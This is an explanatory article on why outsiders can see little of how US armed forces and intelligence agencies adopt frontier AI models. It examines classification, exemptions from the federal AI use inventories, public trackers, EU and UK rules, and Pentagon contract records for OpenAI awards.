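# Opacity of military and intelligence adoption of advanced AI

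## How militaries and intelligence agencies came to use frontier AI, and why outsiders see little of it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). Companies sell them to the public for writing, programming and research. Since about 2024, armed forces and intelligence agencies have been adopting the same models, or close variants of them, for work ranging from drafting memos to planning operations and targeting.

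Military AI predates frontier models. In 2017 the US Department of Defense began Project Maven, which used image recognition to pick out objects in drone footage. The project led to the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which the US military now uses for intelligence and targeting and which includes language models. Image recognition for drones was a specialised purchase, and few people outside defence had reason to track it. Frontier models, by contrast, have hundreds of millions of civilian users, and surveys, indices and company reports track what those users do. These sources cover very little of what soldiers and analysts do with the same products.

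Much of what outsiders do know concerns the United States, so the American terms come first.

### The terms

Officials use the word "frontier" loosely. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". The list in the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* includes OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns Grok), but also Nvidia, which makes chips, and Oracle, which rents out computing power. It also includes Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released a model when TechSpot published *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The number of "frontier" companies with agreements is therefore a poor measure of how many frontier models are in use.

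A classified network is a government computer network that may carry secret or top-secret data and has no connection to the public internet. The Pentagon sorts the cloud services it uses by "Impact Level", a number that rises with the sensitivity of the data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets out the official scale in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The scale has four levels: Level 2 for unclassified information that needs little protection, Level 4 for controlled unclassified information, Level 5 for unclassified information that needs more protection still, and Level 6 for classified information up to Secret.

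The May 2026 agreements cover Level 6 and "Level 7", but DISA's guide has no Level 7 and excludes missions above Secret. Journalists disagreed about what the term meant. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop (2026) describes environments for Top Secret information. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote that both levels stop at Secret. Martin's reading is hard to reconcile with DISA's scale, because Level 6 already goes up to Secret and a further level would add nothing. An earlier edition of the guide had a section on services "Beyond Level 6", which DISA removed "to alleviate confusion", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. "Level 7" most plausibly means Top Secret, but readers cannot confirm this from the official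 scale.

"National security system" is a legal category that is wider than "classified". *National security system*, an entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces the statute. A government information system qualifies if its use involves intelligence, cryptology for national security, command of military forces or part of a weapon, or if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions. It also qualifies if the government keeps it classified by law or executive order. Any one of these criteria is enough, so an unclassified system can qualify, and DISA's Level 5 allows for such systems. Routine administrative systems such as payroll and personnel do not count as mission-critical, so an army's payroll software is usually not a national security system.

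A chatbot fits this scheme badly because an officer can use it both to ask about leave entitlements and to summarize an intelligence report. Whether it is labeled a national security system still matters, because such systems are exempt from many of the disclosure rules that bind civilian agencies.

### From company bans to classified networks

The present arrangements took less than three years to form.

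- January 2024: OpenAI removes a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. In November Meta opens its Llama models to US national security agencies.
- February 2025: Google drops its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.
- June 2025: OpenAI wins a Pentagon award for frontier AI prototypes. Anthropic announces Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work, which can run in top-secret environments according to an unnamed source in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).
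- July 2025: The Pentagon announces awards of up to $200 million each for Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported.
- December 2025: The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff commercial models for unclassified work.
- February–March 2026: Anthropic refuses to accept "any lawful use" of Claude as a contract term. On 4 March it receives a letter designating it a supply chain risk, according to its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.
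- May 2026: The Pentagon announces the eight agreements for classified networks, without Anthropic.
- August 2026: ChatGPT reaches GenAI.mil, as Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported. Grok arrives with it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, gives the size of the workforce that may now use them.
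- September 2026: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, tells reporters that about 90% of the classified work has moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Two weeks later an appeals court upholds one of the two designations against the company, the news in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).
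- October–November 2026: Michael orders a study of how to adopt commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, the subject of MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. Anthropic is contesting the September ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon office that runs GenAI.mil and Maven gets a new name, as in UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

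This record probably reflects growing use. But almost every entry concerns a policy, an award or an opening of access, and hardly any describe what anyone did with a model.

### Six stages of adoption

An army headquarters might want a chatbot for its staff. The commander announces in a speech that every staff officer will have one (*stated intent*). The contracting office buys licences (*purchase*). Security officials approve the software and the accounts open (*access*). Some officers start drafting their weekly memos with it (*routine use*). A year later, the targeting cell has organised its day around the model's summaries and could not keep up without them (*reliance in operations*). The *effect* is whatever difference all this makes in the world, such as faster strikes or a mistake that people working by hand would not have made.

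The process can stall at any of these points. An outsider usually sees only one or two of them and is tempted to guess the rest.

In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be available on GenAI.mil in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker described as months of security testing. A tracker that had logged the June statement of intent as a deployment would have been about two months early, even for a well-publicised product on an unclassified portal.

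The gap between purchase and access can be long. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which draws on Reuters reporting, says newer AI firms described waiting 18 months or more to get onto secret and top-secret networks, a wait since cut to under three months. The agreements themselves were also at different stages. When the Pentagon announced its eight agreements, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalising the details. The department did not say when the models would be available. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) adds that it was "not clear" how the department would use the tools.

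Access is also weak evidence of routine use, let alone of use that matters. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, a count that may well include people who tried the portal once in December. Two officials with access to it spoke anonymously to Vincent in September. One refuses to look at any product that staff have not run through AI at least once. The other pays for Claude at home, saying that 20 minutes there does the work of four hours on government systems, and complained of being unable to build agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with a model) on the portal. Yet in May the department had already credited GenAI.mil users with "hundreds of thousands of agents". The official and the department may mean different things by "agents", and a user count would not show whether they do.

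The most direct statement of the Pentagon's reliance came from Michael, who told reporters that it had been "solely reliant on one model", meaning Claude. Reuters also found staff and contractors reluctant to give Claude up. By Michael's estimate, the department then moved about 90% of the work elsewhere in roughly six months. The reliance may have been shallower than his statement suggested, or the department may have relied on having some frontier model, with the brand mattering less than either side supposed. Michael also described the move as painless, which he had good reason to do because he was in a lawsuit with the company he was replacing.

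Outsiders mostly have to rely on the people who built the tools for accounts of how well they work. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, says an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. That figure covers only one workflow and doesn't show whether the 15-hour version was as good.

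The public may also learn that a model is being relied on without ever seeing the purchase. Claude reached classified settings largely through Palantir's Maven, according to TechSpot, so a search for direct contracts with Anthropic would have missed the main route. The same article says Claude was used during the Iran conflict and the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The government's stated intent can also contradict its practice. Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model while the administration was trying to ban the company from government work.

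### Four reasons outsiders see little

Classification is the most obvious reason outsiders see little of this use. Prompts and outputs on a secret network are secret, and often so is the fact that a particular unit uses a particular tool. The Pentagon itself acknowledges that some material is classified unnecessarily. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo of 5 October 2026 that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov, a trade site. In an August notice, the Air Force blamed the manual process for frequent overclassification and reported a backlog of about 140 million pages of paper records. Some information about military AI is presumably kept from outsiders only because officials classify by default.

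Commercial confidentiality would keep some information from outsiders even if every document were unclassified. DISA lets the officials who approve software ask for a vendor's confidential documentation, but withholds it from general access "to protect the vendor's proprietary information". Special versions of a model are also hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic advertised that its Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they handle classified material. Outsiders know of this difference because the company chose to mention it, and they cannot measure it by testing the public Claude.

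AI vendors may themselves be unable to see how the military uses their models. Civilian prompts pass through the companies' own servers, but prompts on a closed government network may not. DISA requires that cloud systems be able to encrypt stored military data with keys that only the military controls, partly to keep the cloud provider's staff out. That rule covers stored data and the cloud host, so it does not prove that a model's maker cannot see prompts. The Anthropic litigation gives a better hint. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the court ruled as it did "even absent any ability for Anthropic to access or manipulate models after deployment". A company without that access could not publish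 military usage figures.

Not every deployment has to work this way. OpenAI says its agreement is cloud-only, with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates, and claims that this lets it "independently verify" that the military stays within the company's red lines. This is OpenAI's own account of the contract, and a filter that catches forbidden requests does not necessarily count ordinary ones. The Pentagon has not settled the matter either, and the study that Michael ordered in October on how vendors could access customer data on classified networks may take a year.

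The remaining cause is that many civilian trackers do not cover military use. The US Census Bureau's survey of AI use, for instance, samples businesses, so it misses an infantry brigade's use of GenAI.mil, even though the portal is unclassified and the Pentagon advertises how many people use it. Declassifying a network would not add the armed forces to such a survey, nor would it recover logs that a vendor never had.

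Some of the secrecy protects people and operations. An adversary who saw a week of a headquarters' chatbot queries could learn what the headquarters was planning and what it did not know. Even records that look harmless can reveal sensitive information when combined. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, speaking at the same conference as Hetrick, imagined an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected. Asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment of weaknesses that no single document contained. An outsider with enough published usage data might be able to do something similar, so it is unreasonable to expect armed forces to disclose everything. The discussion below examines what the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing, and leaves aside whether armed forces ought to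 use these models.

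## What public AI trackers and government inventories leave out

Most well-known AI trackers leave out armed forces, much as the Census Bureau's business survey does, probably without anyone intending to hide them. Classified deployments don't produce the data these trackers count, such as published test scores or firms' answers to questionnaires. Government AI inventories, however, count uses by public bodies, so they would include military uses if lawmakers and officials had not written exemptions to keep them out.

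### What the civilian trackers count

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Armed forces now buy much the same models as everyone else, so the index is a reasonable guide to the AI capabilities an army could have on its networks, but it does not record whether any army has deployed these models.

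Stanford University's AI Index and the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, both compile evidence published by others, so they include military material only when someone has already released it. Some editions of the AI Index, for example, listed the Pentagon's budget requests for unclassified AI research. A budget request shows what the Pentagon says it intends to do, but not whether any later stage of adoption followed.

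Of the public sources, AI developers' own usage studies come closest to the information an outsider would want about how a military headquarters uses AI. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and sorts them by the kind of work they involve. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) does something similar with messages from consumer accounts. It excludes business customers, so it omits work done on company plans as well as official military use. Soldiers' and analysts' private use can still be included. A defence official who pays for Claude at home could appear in Anthropic's sample, indistinguishable from a civilian, but the same person's queries on a closed government network could not.

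A defence contractor that builds targeting software may well answer the Census Bureau's survey, but its answer adds one business to the total and provides no information about the customer.

Incident databases are the exception, because a classified system can appear in them once a journalist has written about something it did. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, and the incidents monitor of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) both work from public reports of harm. But the journalist first has to learn that AI was involved, which is hard when the harm is an air strike and the people who know what software the planners used may not be allowed to talk about it. An empty military section in such a database would look the same whether there had been no incidents or no reporting.

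| Tracker | Unit counted | Source of the data | Limits on scope | Could a classified deployment appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A model's combined benchmark score | Epoch's tests and published results | Models with enough benchmark results | No, it scores models and not deployments |
| Stanford AI Index | Papers, models, investment, laws and more | Mostly outside datasets and surveys | Varies with each dataset | Only if someone has already published it |
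| International AI Safety Report | Research findings | Published studies and reports | General-purpose AI | Only if someone has already published it |
| Anthropic Economic Index | A conversation or a request from customers' software | Anthropic's usage data | Traffic on Anthropic's own services | No, if the model runs on a closed network |
| OpenAI, *How People Use ChatGPT* | A message | OpenAI's usage data | Consumer plans only | No |
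| Census Bureau business survey | A firm | Questionnaire | Employers outside farming, no government bodies | No |
| AI Incident Database | An event of alleged harm or near-harm | Public reports that editors review | Needs a public report | Yes, once a report exists |
| OECD incidents monitor | An incident or hazard | News articles that software collects and sorts | Needs news coverage | Yes, once the press covers it |

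All of these trackers also miss some civilian use, but what one misses another tends to pick up. OpenAI's study leaves out the bank clerk, but the bank can answer the Census Bureau's survey. Both leave out the staff officer, for unrelated reasons, and no other tracker in the table measures routine use by the armed forces.

### The US inventory and who is exempt from it

The US government also counts its own uses of AI directly. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 told federal agencies to list their current and planned uses. In December 2022, Congress made this a legal requirement in the Advancing American AI Act, which also requires agencies to publish their lists. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces this history. The order covered only "unclassified and nonsensitive" uses, so classified work was excluded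 from the start.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes the yearly instructions for agency AI inventories. An entry under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) can include the problem the tool is meant to solve, the vendor, the date the tool went into operation and its stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired). These details help readers track purchase and access. The entries have no field for how many people use a tool or how often, so they provide weak evidence of routine use and almost no evidence of reliance.

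The Department of Defense and elements of the Intelligence Community don't have to submit an inventory of their AI uses. The exemption covers even harmless tools, because it depends on who owns the tool. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its uses, but a military hospital running the same software on an unclassified network would not have to list it. The Department of Defense's GenAI.mil is exempt for the same reason.

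The intelligence exemption also covers parts of civilian departments. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the Intelligence Community at 18 organisations, and several of them are offices inside departments such as State, Treasury and Energy. The FBI is partly exempt because its intelligence arm belongs to that community. The bureau doubled its listed AI applications in 2025, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, but a reader of the Justice Department's list can't tell how much of the bureau's AI it covers.

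Agencies that do report may leave out any AI that is part of a national security system, even if the tool is unclassified. OMB also excludes basic and applied research, unless the agency intends to use the result or the AI already influences decisions about people.

Agencies report the remaining uses to OMB but can omit them from the public version for reasons that US freedom-of-information law permits. OMB forbids agencies from withholding an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment, and requires them to publish the rest of an entry if only some details are sensitive. OMB therefore has a record of any use that the Department of Agriculture, for example, withholds from the public, but the guidance creates no such record for the Pentagon.

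Even if Congress ended the Pentagon's exemption, much of what staff do on GenAI.mil would barely appear in the inventory, because OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively instead of one by one. These include drafting documents, summarizing long reports, generating code and searching an agency's own information. If a use isn't "high-impact" (roughly, one that serves as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people), the agency only certifies that it exists.

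The guidance does require the Pentagon to report when it waives risk-management rules. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a rule for a particular high-impact use, but must then report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. OMB's table of deadlines exempts only the intelligence agencies from this. Even when the use itself is too secret to make public, the agency must publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. This could provide a small public record of risky military uses outside national security systems, or just as easily none, since an agency that never labels a use high-impact needs no waivers.

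Under President Biden, OMB planned to make agencies publish aggregate figures on the AI uses they did not list individually, including classified and Defense Department uses, according to Alder, a reporter for the trade site FedScoop. She wrote that it was unclear when the figures would appear. OMB has since replaced the memorandum behind the 2024 reporting, and its 2025 table of deadlines does not include this requirement.

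### How many uses, and from how many agencies

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the total as 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, and Global Government Forum repeats both figures. The 2025 total agrees with every other count, but the comparison with the previous year is wrong, or at least misleading.

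The count of 1,757 AI uses in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024, one day after submissions were due, and covers the 37 agencies that had reported by then. The Department of Justice was not among them. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that late entries raised the 2024 total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. FedAgent reports 315 Justice entries for 2025, a 31% rise, which implies about 240 in 2024. The department therefore probably accounts for well over half of the 376 uses missing from the December count. The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* offers a 2024 file "current as of December 16, 2024", which may help explain why the early number remained in use.

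Disclosed federal AI use rose 69% in 2025 from the final 2024 total. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of three years of inventories, uses that figure, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* rounds it up to 70%.

The number of reporting agencies is less certain. Government Executive and Global Government Forum both give 56. Brookings counted 41, as did *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a little-known site that rebuilt its tables from OMB's data file. FedScoop put it at roughly 40. Most likely, 56 agencies sent OMB something and 41 of them listed at least one individual use. An agency that uses no AI still has to notify OMB, and one that uses only common office tools can certify them collectively. None of the sources confirms this explanation, but 41 is the better figure for how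 many agencies have entries to read.

Global Government Forum reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the uses, but the rebuilt data file shows 1,480, with 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilot. The file also shows 1,479 in pre-deployment and 314 retired, which leaves 338 entries in none of the four stages. Those 338 entries exactly equal the difference between the two figures. Whoever produced the larger figure seems to have subtracted the pre-deployment and retired uses from the total and counted everything left as deployed or in pilot.

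Even the 69% rise partly reflects a change in what NASA reports. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425 after it began including research projects that it had previously left out. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much. Without NASA, the government-wide rise is about 51%. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, said the growth probably reflected both better reporting and new uses, as well as NASA's increase.

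Assuming that the Pentagon keeps pace with the civilian agencies is a poor way to estimate military adoption. The civilian growth rate is 105%, 69% or 51%, depending on the choice of baseline and on whether NASA is counted. All three figures measure growth in the number of inventory entries, and one entry may be a single laboratory's image classifier while another is a chatbot open to a whole department. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, which the total of 3,611 entries does not show.

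The inventory has better information on which companies supply the AI. Government Executive found 102 uses that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, and 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. When the administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude, outsiders could look up roughly where civilian agencies depended on it. There is no similar list for checking the Pentagon's claim that it has moved about 90% of the classified work off Claude.

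### What the Pentagon counts for itself

In a statement accompanying a spending law for 2021, Congress directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to produce an inventory of all the department's AI activities within 120 days, with the budget line for each. The center delivered a first version in April 2021. The inventory never became public in full, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit that ran from September 2020 to February 2022. The published audit is the public version of a more sensitive report, and GAO had to cut the details of how the center built the inventory and planned to extend it.

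The April 2021 inventory contained 685 "project and line item accounts" that included AI-related work. These accounts are budgeting units rather than individual tools or uses. One account might fund a dozen AI projects, or a radar with a small machine learning component, so the total can't be meaningfully compared with the civilian figure of 3,611.

The center told Congress that the list was incomplete. It left out all classified activities, and also everything funded from operations and maintenance, the budget that pays for running the armed forces day to day. The stated reason was mundane: staff had not fully converted the budget documents for those activities into a form that a computer could read. GAO reported that no one could estimate how many activities were missing. For frontier models the operations and maintenance gap may matter as much as the classified one, since a software subscription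 is the sort of thing that such money often pays for. (The inventory predates ChatGPT, so it had no chatbots to miss.)

Even with better data entry, the center could not have added up what the department spent on AI, because the Pentagon's budget had no separate line for it. The center also found AI hard to track because it is usually built into other systems. GAO surveyed 39 organisations in the department and found no consistent definition of AI and no consistent method of identifying or reporting it. Even insiders with full clearance faced these problems. In 2022, at least, the opacity came partly from the department not knowing what AI it had, and declassifying every document would not have revealed its total AI spending.

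The center planned a second phase to add classified work, operations and maintenance, and funding. It hoped to meet the rest of Congress's requirements by August 2022, but the official in charge warned that the information could still be incomplete. GAO faulted the department for having no full schedule for the work, and the department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations.

GAO reports that six of its recommendations to the Pentagon are now closed as implemented, including the one on the AI inventory. GAO had asked for a roadmap towards a complete inventory, and it closed the recommendation after the department gave OMB a high-level plan with tasks and dates, which GAO judged to meet the intent. GAO does not say the inventory itself is complete. In the recommendation still open, GAO asked the department to define who is responsible for what in its AI work. In August 2026 officials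 estimated that they would finish the documents by April 2027, five years after the audit.

The clearest official position is in the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*. The statement is undated but probably dates from the last weeks of 2024, because it refers to a plan published in September 2024 and a deadline of 10 January. The department notes that the Advancing American AI Act exempts it from the inventory. It commits to maintaining "an internal AI use case inventory, in line with requirements for other federal agencies", and reports no waivers.

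If the department kept that promise, it has a list of AI uses in roughly the civilian format, and uses are a better unit than GAO's budget accounts. But the phrase "building an initial list" suggests the work was at an early stage. The statement also responded to OMB memorandum M-24-10, which GAO notes OMB rescinded and replaced in April 2025. It is not clear whether the department still maintains the list or to what extent it covers classified systems.

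The same gap affects Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's 2025 review of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) covered 12 agencies, including the Department of Defense. GAO could count uses at the other 11, where the total rose from 32 to 282 in a year. It left Defense out of the count because the department is exempt from the inventories, and included it only in the part of the review about the difficulties officials face.

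### The European and British rules

Under Article 2(3), the European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that an organisation markets, puts into service or uses *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as defence ministries, because it applies to any type of organisation. The Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but it does not require organisations to register purely military systems there.

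The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If police later use an army's surveillance software for ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. The Act might also cover an army's personnel or medical system, on the argument that its purpose isn't military as such, whereas the American exemption would remove it because of who owns it. It is harder to say whether the Act covers a general-purpose chatbot with both office and intelligence uses, and much would depend on how the ministry set it up. The article also concerns AI *systems* rather than models. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must still document it even if armies are among its customers, but that documentation would not reveal what the armies do with the model.

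Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Tools that help analysts sort intercepted messages would mostly fall outside this requirement, regardless of secrecy. When a tool does qualify, departments can withhold information on grounds like those in the Freedom of Information Act, which include defence and national security. The Act does not cover the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

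Allies' rules therefore don't give outsiders a way around the American exemptions. The European approach might cover more of a military's administrative software, but none of these rules would produce a public record of a model used in a targeting cell.

### Whether the exemption costs much, given how poor the civilian lists are

A sceptic could reply that outsiders lose little by the exemption, because the agencies that do report produce poor inventories. GAO found incomplete data in the inventories for fiscal year 2022. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) says that a 2025 description is typically just one sentence, with too little context to understand what the tool is for. The Justice Department acknowledges that its own list is incomplete. Brookings points out that the whole inventory also omits any AI deployed through the Department of Government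 Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that the administration set up in 2025.

The most serious gaps are in the entries for high-impact uses. Agencies must describe the testing, monitoring and appeal procedures for each such use they have deployed, but more than 85% of those entries in 2025 lacked some of the required information. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards in 2025 than the year before. If agencies with a legal duty to report leave out this much, a Pentagon inventory would presumably lack detail as well.

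Outsiders know about these faults in the government's AI inventories because they could check the published lists. Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category. Nine were Justice Department law-enforcement uses, and the 32 included tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision, a definition Wirtschafter called "extremely narrow". A reporter could ask NASA why its listed uses jumped from 18 to 425 and get an answer. Anyone who compares the two files can see an error in the 2024 baseline.

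Outsiders can do none of this with the Pentagon's internal list. If the department downgraded 32 uses next year, nobody outside would have a previous edition to compare, and a journalist would not know which office to call. Researchers can check what civilian agencies report in other ways, such as a study that looks for machine-written text in government documents, but these checks are most useful when there is a reported figure to test.

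The sceptic is more convincing about what a Pentagon inventory would contain. If Congress removed only the department's blanket exemption, the separate exclusion for national security systems would remain. The public would get a list of military medical, recruiting, maintenance and office tools, with vendors and dates, but would learn nothing new about Maven or the models on classified networks. The inventory would also be out of date for anything that changes quickly. The 2025 lists went to OMB in December and came out in combined form in April, so a tool that an agency adopted just after the December deadline could take well over a year to appear. Reporting operational use would require a different kind of scheme. In the meantime, outsiders have looked for evidence of that use in records the government keeps for other reasons, starting with spending records.

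## What American spending records show

The Department of Defense may keep its list of AI uses private, but it has to account for its spending, and part of that accounting is public. When a company sells a model directly to the department, the sale usually appears in at least one public record. These records are easy to misread, however. One purchase from OpenAI is listed as $200 million in one official record and $2 million in another.

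### One award, followed through the records

On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI (HQ0883-25-9-0012) to develop prototypes of frontier AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The buyer was the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs GenAI.mil and Maven. Few purchases of this kind have had as much publicity, so the records for this one are probably among the most detailed.

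A purchase could appear first in the budget. Every year the department sends Congress a request with long justifications, arranged by programme. The OpenAI money came from research and development funds for fiscal year 2025. The department published its request for that year in March 2024, only two months after OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses, so the request could hardly have named the company. Suppliers are rarely named in budget documents anyway, and in 2022 the Pentagon's budget documents had no separate line for AI.

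Every working day the Defense Department publishes a list of new contract awards above a threshold, in recent years $7.5 million. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes procurement records, still carries the paragraph about OpenAI on its page *HQ08832590012*. The agreement had "a value of $200,000,000", and the department obligated $1,999,998 when it signed.

The department could pay OpenAI up to $200 million under the agreement, an amount called the *ceiling*. It had so far legally committed only $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling, an amount called the *obligation*.

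Contracting officials enter purchases in the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the government's main purchasing database since 1978. According to *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*, by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the database, it covers unclassified purchases above the micro-purchase threshold (now $15,000 for most goods) and later changes of any size to those purchases. The Pentagon's entries normally become public only after 90 days, a delay meant to stop adversaries from working out current operations from current purchases.

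Congress created USAspending.gov to show taxpayers where federal money goes. The website takes in procurement data from FPDS every day, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency*. But the law did not require agencies to report the OpenAI agreement there, because of the agreement's legal form.

That form was an *other transaction agreement* (OTA). Ordinary contracts have to follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard rulebook for purchases, but officials negotiate the terms of an OTA from a "blank sheet of paper", as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains. Companies that would turn down a normal Pentagon contract may accept an OTA, partly because they don't have to set up a special accounting system for the government. Most OTAs pay for prototypes, but the legal definition of a prototype includes a new defence application of a commercial technology,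 so a chatbot can qualify.

In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the department to use OTAs by default for purchases on its software pathway, the process it designed for buying software quickly. The gap in USAspending's coverage of OTAs is therefore likely to affect many AI purchases.

### A hundredfold difference between official figures

A year after the award, the obligation had barely moved. HigherGov's copy from June 2026 still puts the total at $2.0 million. By the last change to the record, on 31 March 2026, officials had extended the agreement by a year to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. (The extra dollar may just be a clerical device for entering the extension.)

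The database fields omit the $200 million ceiling given in the announcement. They list a potential value of about $2 million and a status of "100% funded". Someone who had only the database would conclude that OpenAI had a small agreement and that the department had already committed all the money. The record also places the work in Las Vegas, while the description a few lines above puts most of it in the Washington area.

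A year after it was announced, the OpenAI award looked much like other large Pentagon technology contracts, which tend to have huge headline values, long terms and small guaranteed payments. Early press coverage had misread the obligation. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* called the $2 million already committed and the July 2026 completion date a "stark contrast" to those contracts, which was a reasonable guess at the time.

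The Pentagon may have spent more on OpenAI's models than the $2 million obligated under this one agreement. It could be paying through another agreement, and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil in August 2026, after the date of HigherGov's copy. Still, the figures show that a ceiling is a bad measure of spending. The four frontier AI awards made in or before July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. If the other three companies started with obligations as small as OpenAI's, the department had committed about $8 million.

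Contracts for technologies other than chatbots can also have large gaps between their ceilings and the amounts obligated. Microsoft's agreement to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets had a ceiling of $21.9 billion. The Army later cut the programme back after technical problems, and by April 2025 it had obligated about $1.4 billion, or 6%, according to GAO.

### The agreement that almost nobody noticed

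US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, made its own agreement with OpenAI on 16 October 2025. The entry reproduced in HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists a value of $3.5 million, all of it obligated, over one year. The whole description is "AI PLATFORM TRAINING", which could mean teaching staff to use ChatGPT or training a model on the command's data. The product code belongs to the federal category for education and training, which favours the first reading.

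The award went almost unmentioned until March 2026, when the journalist Jack Poulson wrote about it in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. According to Poulson, the only earlier discussion by a human being seems to have been a LinkedIn post from a procurement analysis company about a week before. The disclosure lag (the time between an event and the first public report of it) was therefore roughly five months. Poulson's article cites a newspaper report of 20 March, so it appeared at least 155 days after the agreement began. If the LinkedIn post counts as the first report, the lag was about 148 days.

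| | Chief Digital and AI Office | US Cyber Command |
|---|---|---|
| Start of agreement | 16 June 2025 | 16 October 2025 |
| Announced ceiling | $200 million | None announced |
| Potential value in the database | $1,999,999 | $3,500,000 |
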